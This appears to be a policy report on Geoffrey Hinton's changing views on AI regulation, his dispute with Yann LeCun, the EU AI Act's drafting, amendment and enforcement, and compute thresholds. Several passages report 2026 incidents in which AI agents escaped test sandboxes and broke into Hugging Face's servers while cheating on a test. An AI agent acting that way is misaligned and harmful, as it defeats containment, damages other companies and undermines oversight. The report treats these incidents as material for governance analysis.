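In May 2023 Hinton opposed a pause in AI development. He had not signed the open letter that asked for one that March, and Fortune (2023) reports that he called the idea "utterly unrealistic", partly because China would not stop if the United States did. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety. Yet he had told the New York Times in the same week that companies should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them. He seems to have thought that restraint was desirable but unachievable.

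Hinton said that only global regulation could end the race, but that it might be impossible because governments have no way of knowing whether a company or country is working on AI in secret. His best hope was that leading scientists would work together on ways to control the technology.

By the autumn of 2025, Hinton was signing demands for binding rules. *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* (Jackson, 2025) describes one that asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI systems must never do, such as copying themselves without human intervention. A month later, he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*.

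In November 2026 he proposed an authority, like the US Food and Drug Administration, that would require companies to provide good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that he compared today's practice to thalidomide, a drug from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects. He said that case had taught people that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it". Portfolio adds that he supports a plan by Finland's president, backed by 32 other countries, for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and common standards.

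Hinton has also become less willing to accept competition with China as a reason to keep developing AI. In 2023 it was one of his reasons for opposing a pause. When Kennedy asked him in 2026 about Anthropic's argument that it should continue in case China gets there first, he was not convinced. She places him firmly among those who want to slow down.

His statements suggest two reasons for the change, though he has not presented them that way. First, he believes the resources he asked for never arrived. He told the Geneva conference that "maybe one percent" of the work on AI went into making it safe, which is his guess. Second, he lost confidence in the companies. He praised Google in 2023, but in his Nobel speech he criticised companies that chase short-term profits, and by November 2026 he believed that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks and would "rather have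 the money". When the Guardian asked about Trump's preference for letting the industry police itself, he replied that oil and asbestos companies would have liked that too, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

His advice does not fit well with his shortest forecast. The kind of authority he describes needs a statute, trained staff and a way of judging the evidence, and the statute alone could take years, as the EU's AI Act did. If people had little more than a year from September 2026, such an authority would almost certainly open too late, and only steps that companies or existing agencies could take immediately would help. The proposal makes more sense if there is much more time than he told Congress.

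Zhao (2025) reports that Hinton has also suggested a safeguard based on design rather than law. Developers would build AI with "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people and keep those values even if it could rewrite its own code. In his comparison, humans are the babies. Many safeguards assume that people must stay in charge, and his idea abandons that assumption. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that Mint describes, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down a dangerous system. That requirement is sensible for systems that people can still switch off, but it would be obsolete for the kind Hinton has in mind. How to build a maternal instinct into software remains an open question.

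### Radiologists and his record as a forecaster

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said of Hinton on a New York Times podcast in September 2026, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Critics usually point to Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans.

Accounts of that prediction vary, but it was wrong in either version. *Fool's Expertise* (Cantrill, 2026) reports that Hinton said radiology would cease to exist by 2021 and that nobody should train any more radiologists. Hinton remembers a narrower claim, that AI would read all medical scans within five years. In a BBC interview summarised by Stellar Moments, he said he had been "off by a factor of two or so, maybe even a factor of three" and that the change was now happening. His correction moves the date to between 2026 and 2031.

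Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong about more than the date. Cantrill points out that radiologists do much more than interpret images, so they would still have work to do even if a system read every scan perfectly. Hinton knew what a neural network could learn but misunderstood what the job involved. His advice to stop training radiologists was worse than the forecast, because acting early on an expert's prediction can do harm. If medical schools had followed the advice in 2016, hospitals would have had fewer radiologists in 2021, when they still needed people to read scans.

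Cantrill makes the same complaint about Hinton's warnings of extinction, which he thinks go far beyond Hinton's expertise. This is a good reason to give little weight to the figure of 10 to 20 per cent, but a weaker objection to Hinton's forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which are within his field. Hinton has also underestimated AI's progress, since by his own account he did not believe ten years ago that it would get as far as it has.

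| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI will read all medical scans within five years | 2016 | Wrong |
| General-purpose AI in 20 years or less | March 2023 | Open until 2043, and he gave no definition |
| AI will quickly get better at reasoning | May 2023 | Right |
| 10 to 20% chance that AI takes control | April 2025 | No single outcome could refute it |
| "Maybe a year" left to control AI | September 2026 | He named no event to check |
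| A "Chernobyl"-scale event | November 2026 | Open until the end of 2027 |

Huang was therefore wrong to say "all", but Hinton's record is too short and too vague to show that he forecasts well. Hinton answered that he had not been predicting anything specific. He told the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison works if people lose little by staying off the bus, but Hinton himself thinks AI could bring a kind of radical abundance, so giving it up might mean losing a lot. A bus company could also estimate its crash rate from past journeys, but nobody has such data for AI takeovers.

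Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that Hinton, arguing against Huang on CNN, said nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, and suggested that Nvidia had a commercial interest in rapid development. But if nobody can calculate the risk, Hinton's own 10 per cent estimate is no more scientific than Huang's claim that there is virtually no chance of extinction by 2030. How much to spend on a danger of unknown size is therefore a matter of judgement.

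### The scientists' letter and Yann LeCun

On 13 October 2026, the day of his first Guardian interview that autumn, Hinton joined Bengio and about 400 scientists from 34 countries in an open letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the signatories want an international body to set standards for containing such models and to keep a registry of serious security incidents, which it would eventually make public. They also want developers to cut the models off from all outside networks at first, and independent overseers to check the arrangements. A University of Toronto professor says in *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) that fears about models breaking out during tests directly prompted the letter.

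The signatories ask developers to adopt strict containment at once, while governments work towards formal oversight. This suits a short deadline better than a new approval authority does, because developers can start containment without legislation. But the letter says that voluntary commitments are not enough, and containment would be voluntary until governments act. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

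LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA does not give his reason, but two weeks earlier he had told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents were "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the sandboxes (isolated environments for testing software) were "leaky and horribly designed". He also thought many AI companies lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

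Behind this is a technical disagreement about how far large language models can advance. LeCun considers them overrated and expects them to reach a dead end, as The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported in October 2025. If he is right, rules written for today's models will stay current for longer than METR's trend suggests. The models have kept improving since then, but they could still reach a limit later. The attack on Hugging Face did not require human-level intelligence, so a dead end would not by itself end such incidents.

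LeCun's view of what the agents were trying to do has stronger support. In July, Marcus also concluded in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that they had followed instructions and formed no goals of their own. They were trying to cheat on a test, with some of the usual guardrails switched off. Marcus still thought the incident should serve as a warning, because nobody can guarantee that future models won't do similar things. According to Mint, OpenAI said that its systems took actions that people had not directly commanded. So the agents themselves chose to break into another company's servers to reach the goal people had given them.

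Bengio saw the incident as a sign that agents are willing to cheat and deceive. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objected to this language. She argues in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* that deceptive behaviour by a system is evidence about the developer's tests and safeguards, and that calling the agent reckless shifts the blame away from the company. Up to this point she agrees with LeCun, whose interview came later. But she concludes from the same diagnosis that companies need legal duties, including tests before deployment, incident reports and liability for foreseeable harm. The letter's demands follow even more directly, since anyone who believes that companies build bad sandboxes because they don't understand security has a reason to want a containment standard.

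LeCun's main worry about regulation is that large companies will shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. A containment standard could have this effect if isolated test facilities cost small firms proportionately more. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the standard only to models with serious hacking abilities, the letter's subject, but they would need a reliable way to identify them.

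The deepest disagreement between Hinton and LeCun is over whether people will always be able to learn from failures. LeCun treats an escape as an engineering fault, of the kind engineers routinely find and fix. Hinton accepts that people can recover from the accidents he expects soon, even from a "Chernobyl", but he fears a later system that takes control, because then "you don't get a second chance". The incidents of 2026 cannot settle this, since people recovered from them. If LeCun is right, governments can wait to write many of their rules until something has gone wrong, but if Hinton is right, the most important rules have to apply before then.

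## The EU AI Act, overtaken while it was being written

The European Commission proposed the AI Act early, in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a large language model. But the proposal had a gap that legislators spent much of the next three years filling. The Commission could not enforce the rules that filled it until August 2026, and by then AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked other companies.

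### Rules sorted by intended use

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by what they were for. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. An annex listed "high-risk" uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Almost all other uses would carry no new duties.

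Most of the high-risk duties fell on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The provider had to manage risks, check its data and document its tests in light of the system's intended purpose, which the proposal defined as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider".

Regulating an AI system by its intended purpose works for a program that ranks job applicants. Its developer knows that employers will use it to choose staff, so it can check whether the training data represent women fairly and how often the program rejects good candidates. The approach fails for a large language model because the developer has no single purpose to test it for. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the proposal, and customers could use it to rank applicants, write poems or answer exam questions. If a recruitment firm had built a hiring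 tool on GPT-3, the firm would have become the provider of a high-risk system and had to document training data it had never seen, while OpenAI, which had seen the data, would have had no duties under the proposal.

Tekla Emborg writes in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the Commission's proposal for the AI Act did not anticipate models like ChatGPT and GPT-4. This is true, but GPT-3 was already on sale, so the Commission also overlooked an existing model.

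Technology-neutral drafting would not have helped. The 2021 text defined AI by a list of techniques, which the Commission could update. The final Act defines it by what a system does, which is to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Large language models fit both definitions. The drafters' mistake was to assume that one company builds one product for one job, and neutral wording does not protect a law against changes its drafters did not foresee.

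### What changed before and after ChatGPT

The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states sit, and the European Parliament each had to settle a position before they could negotiate a common text. On 29 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, the Slovenian government, which was chairing the Council's work, circulated a draft with an article on general-purpose AI. Under this draft, releasing a general-purpose system would not by itself bring a company under the law, and whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose would have to comply. In May 2022 France, the next chair, proposed instead that the maker of a general-purpose system should have to meet many of the high-risk requirements if others might use it for high-risk purposes.

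The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to affect the text. Ministers kept the French idea but gave the Commission 18 months from the law's entry into force to work out how the requirements would apply. They also let a company avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

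On 14 June 2023, Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for duties that applied regardless of how a model was used. Developers of what it called foundation models would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register each model in an EU database. For models that generate text or images, they would also have to summarise the copyrighted material used in training. In November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models. Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023.

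General-purpose AI was already on the agenda before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT probably helped change how legislators approached it. The Council had been trying to extend rules about uses of AI to the companies that made the models. After ChatGPT's release, legislators wrote rules for the models themselves.

Legislators kept the AI Act's high-risk list, which still covers hiring tools, and added a new chapter beside it. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, therefore overstates the change when he writes in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* that the risk-based approach "collapsed" once such models appeared.

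### What the general-purpose chapter requires

All providers of general-purpose AI models have to prepare technical documentation and tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do. They also need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training content. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these duties and the further ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. Providers of those models must

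- evaluate them, including through organised attempts to find weaknesses and misuses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a criterion many researchers dispute. Publishing a model under an open licence can remove some of the documentation duties, but not if the model carries systemic risk.

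Most of these duties set a goal without naming a test or technique, so a developer cannot escape them by building its next model differently. The Act mostly leaves the definition of an adequate evaluation to other documents.

### Sixty-three months

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 29 November 2021 | A Council draft first covers general-purpose AI |
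| 6 December 2022 | The Council settles its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament settles its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators agree |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament and then the Council approve the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |

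The later dates come from the Act itself, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

The EU took 63 months to get from the proposal to the enforcement powers. For general-purpose models, it took seven months to notice them, up to the Slovenian draft, 32 to decide on the rules and 24 to apply them. Counting from GPT-3 raises the time to notice to about 18 months and the total to about 74. The total is a year shorter if counted only until the duties became binding in August 2025, but nobody could fine a company for ignoring them during the following year. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into line.

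The decision stage, which took half the time and is the obvious one to shorten, gave legislators time to correct the proposal. If the Council and Parliament had finished in early 2022, the Slovenian draft suggests that the makers of general-purpose models would have had no duties. Legislators were lucky that ChatGPT arrived while they could still change the text. After 2024, they had to rely on the Act's own provisions for changing it.

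### How the Act can change

| Means | Who acts | How fast | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk list (Article 7) | Commission, by delegated act | Drafting, then three to six months | Apparently none |
| Systemic-risk criteria (Article 51) | Commission, by delegated act | Drafting, then three to six months | Apparently none |
| Periodic review (Article 112) | Commission | Every year for two lists, every four years for the whole Act | Public consultation on both lists in 2025 |
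| Code of practice | AI Office with independent experts | Just over nine months for the first version | Published July 2025 |
| Technical standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Requested in May 2023, due April 2025 | Late |
| Scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | Can send a warning at any time | Advice on evaluating models |
| Amending law | Commission proposes, Parliament and Council decide | Just over eight months for the 2026 Omnibus | In force July 2026 |

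Article 7 lets the Commission add, alter or remove high-risk uses. An added use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as great a risk as uses already on the list. According to Verfassungsblog, Parliament had wanted the Commission to be able to add whole areas too, but the final Act does not allow this.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its advice. If a school used a companion to assess its pupils, the Commission could deal with that under Article 7, because education is one of the eight areas on the Act's list. A companion that simply talks to lonely adults fits none of those areas, so making it high-risk would take a new law.

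Under Article 51, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators to keep up with developments such as more efficient algorithms. It can also classify a single model below the threshold as a systemic risk without a delegated act, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users. An outdated threshold therefore need not exempt a dangerous model, as long as the Commission notices the model.

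EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The Commission can use them to revise a threshold or a documentation form, for example, but not to create a new duty for the makers of frontier models.

Under Article 97, the Commission consults national experts and adopts the delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. METR's recent estimates show the time horizon doubling about every four months, so the time horizon on its tasks could roughly double during the waiting period. The Commission's delegated powers last for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either institution can also revoke them at any time.

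These checks address a concern Emborg raises, that a Commission with wide powers would be changing the law without the active approval of elected politicians. She is less convincing on a second objection, that an easily changed list will put off investors. She replies that the EU is investing billions in AI, but public investment does not help a company predict which rules it will face next year.

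Article 112 requires the Commission to check every year whether the high-risk list (Annex III) and the list of prohibited practices need changing. The Commission can amend the high-risk list itself, within the limits of Article 7, but only legislators can add a prohibition. It has to report by August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new areas, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. After that, both reports are due every four years, a longer period than the EU took to pass the Act.

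The code of practice is easier to revise, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can organise a revision without a vote in Parliament. Independent experts wrote the code to show companies how to meet the Act's duties for these models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. They published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties applied.

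But companies do not have to sign. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, Meta did not, and Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance another way.

The scientific panel is meant to help the Commission notice problems. It can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission then decides how to respond.

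### Late standards and the Omnibus

Technical standards matter most for the high-risk rules, which are also written as goals. A hiring tool must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the data behind it must be sufficiently representative. A developer can't tell from these words how many errors are too many. Standards are supposed to supply the tests and procedures. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duty, so it doesn't have to build its own case for what "appropriate" means.

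In May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards that would supply its technical details. Their committees, which work by consensus, missed the April 2025 deadline. This left companies with little detailed guidance as they prepared for the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. Technology-neutral drafting had kept the details out of the statute, but writing them into standards still caused a delay.

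On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would start once standards and other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025). Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position with fixed dates instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, and the final law has fixed dates.

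| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and education (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals, the part of an EU law that gives its reasons, attribute the delay to the late standards, as does an earlier text from the Council of the EU (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that countries were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules, so the original date might not have held even if the standards had been on time.

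A fixed date is easier for companies to plan around than one that depends on a future Commission decision. But if the standards are late again, the duties will apply without them unless legislators postpone the duties again. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another delay.

The postponement will have effects after December 2027, because high-risk systems already on the market by then fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly, apart from special rules for systems that public authorities use. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the tool ever having to meet the requirements. For this kind of software, the delay probably does more harm by leaving job applicants unprotected than by letting the rules become outdated.

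Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's final text (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The procedure took just over eight months, about a fifth as long as the Act's. The Omnibus was narrower than the Act and everyone faced the same deadline, but it shows that the ordinary procedure need not take years.

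Members of Parliament also used the Omnibus to ban the sale in the EU of AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, so it went from first draft to application in about a year at most. Developers do not need a long technical standard to understand it, but some borderline cases are still unclear, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about such apps on the day the ban took effect. It made those requests under the Digital Services Act because that law already covers large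 platforms.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Office gained its enforcement powers days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

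The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and says the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

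In Lisbon, Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the escaped agents the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission first approached them about the incidents in October. Even that was at least two months after the companies' own disclosures.

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor, Uuk adds. The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson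 would confirm only the requests for information. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, and Euronews raises the same question in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The New York Times called this a murky area for enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

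The Commission could respond by pointing to Article 55, which, as KultureGeek notes, obliges providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them. That duty would make little sense if the Act exempted everything before release. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, although its drafters were presumably thinking of planned trials, not an agent that unexpectedly ends up on another company's servers.

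Coverage may depend largely on whether a company had already released the model involved. If it had, the case for coverage is strong, because the company already had a duty to manage the model's risks. The case is weaker for a model the company has never released, and some of the most dangerous models may be unreleased. If the Commission loses on this point, it cannot close the gap with a delegated act and would have to propose another law.

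### Schrepel, Virkkunen and the question of learning

In October 2026, according to Arab48, Virkkunen called the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue systems, defended its ability to keep up with developments and said its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Commission had also drawn on its scientific panel's recommendations and told companies how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow.

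Schrepel, writing a year or so earlier, called the idea of a "future-proof" AI Act an illusion. He objected that nobody monitors the Act's effects continuously, that yearly reviews are too rare, and that delegated acts are slow and often political. The Commission also decides how the law should change, so every change has to wait for a single institution. He was answering the economist Mario Draghi, who had called for a pause. Schrepel thought a pause, which is most of what the Omnibus provides, would only postpone the Act's design flaws.

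He and Virkkunen could both be right. She claims that today's duties cover today's risks, while his claim is about how the EU will find out that a duty no longer works and how long it will take to replace it.

Her claim holds up fairly well on paper. The duty to reduce systemic risks was broad enough to cover agents that hack other companies, and the code of practice listed cyberattacks and loss of control a year before the attack on Hugging Face. The main legal doubt concerns the research exemption. The practical difficulty is getting information. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, even though companies must report serious ones, and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

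Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk). In November, several civil society groups and researchers complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Checking them would require many more people than the 40 or so the New York Times counted in the AI Office's safety unit, but no change to the law's wording.

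Schrepel's diagnosis is partly out of date and partly too harsh. Providers of systemic-risk models already have to report serious incidents, so the Commission gets some information continuously. His remark about slow delegated acts must rest on experience with other EU laws, since the Commission does not seem to have used one to change the high-risk list or the systemic-risk criteria. But he is right that nobody has to amend the AI Act when the evidence changes. Because the high-risk duties start only in December 2027, the first yearly reviews cannot draw on any experience of them.

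He proposes that companies report machine-readable data, and that the law set thresholds, such as a number of incidents or a cost to small firms, above which it would have to be revised. The Commission would then no longer decide when to start a revision. The thresholds would also be hard to design. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents but might count as one incident, and a company that missed or hid its incidents would delay the revision. Legislators would still have to agree on the new text, which was the longest stage the first time.

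Europe's leaders have shown more interest in catching up with American and Chinese developers than in rewriting the Act. They first discussed AI in depth in Dublin on 13 November 2026, more than five and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act, and heard from Hinton and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, talked about seven large computing centres and at least €500 billion of investment for Europe's technological independence, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said experience with the AI Act would help the EU shape international standards (InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026)).

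Reports of the meeting mention no plan to amend the Act. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Commission will have decided by then whether to open its first formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

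## Legal thresholds based on training compute

Lawmakers use two thresholds of training compute, the computation used to train a model, to identify the most capable AI models. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The other threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is ten times higher. It first appeared in a 2023 US executive order and has since spread to US bills and state laws.

Lawmakers chose compute largely because a company can work it out before it trains a model. They care about what the model can do, but nobody can test that until the model exists. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so developers plan them in detail and know roughly how much compute they will need.

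### Estimating training compute

The usual approximation for a language model is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

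6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used a similar amount, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, to train Llama 3.1-405B.

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 10^25 operations would take about 4,100 chips three months. In practice, chips run well below their maximum speed, so a developer would need more chips. A cloud provider can do this calculation from its own records without seeing the model or its data, which gives regulators a way to check what a developer tells them.

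Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* explains that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made data centres verify the identity of customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. A developer could have avoided this check by splitting one training run across several companies' data centres and staying below that amount at each.

For some models, the compute estimate also depends on which parameters are counted. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the model in the example used a tenth of its 400 billion parameters at a time, the formula would give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for all of them, which is above the EU threshold, but 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the active ones, which is below it. The computer actually performs the smaller number of operations. But Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute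 Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, recommends counting every expert, because the model's performance depends on all of them, and criticizes the policies of the time for not specifying which to count.

Even an exact count of training compute would be a poor measure of danger by itself. Heim and Koessler say that more compute makes a model better at predicting its data, better prediction tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

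Training compute also tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They assume a low price for renting chips and leave out staff and experiments, so the real costs were higher. Thresholds this high exempt universities and most start-ups without naming them.

### How 10^26 spread

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to tell the government about such models, including planned ones, and report how they protected the weights and the results of their tests for dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

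| Date | Measure that uses 10^26 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 |
| 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework, a federal export rule | Dropped May 2025 |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 |
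| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Under revision in November 2026 |

The last row comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26, came out in February 2025. The executive order had ended a month earlier, so it may never have covered a publicly available model. This was partly deliberate. Heim and Koessler explain that the American threshold was meant for models beyond the best then available, while the EU's also covered the leading models already on the market.

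The order told the Commerce Secretary to update the threshold regularly, and Heim and Koessler thought somebody should check it at least every couple of months. The threshold was still 10^26 when Trump revoked the order. Hooker found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number. She thinks the American figure probably influenced the EU's debate.

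Using the same number in several laws helps companies because they have only one figure to track. But a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 is more capable than one trained with the same number in 2023, so lawmakers who copied the number later set their threshold at a higher level of capability.

The order's separate threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data such as DNA, set at 10^23 operations, was out of date sooner. Hooker reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded it sixfold but did not appear clearly more dangerous than earlier models. She also points out that a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

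### More models above the threshold

More models are crossing the legal thresholds as training compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Epoch lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP through mid-2025. Another 22 are probably below that level, but Epoch cannot rule out that they exceed it.

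Many of these entries are rough estimates because developers often don't publish the numbers used in the formula. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, and that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. When these numbers are missing, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

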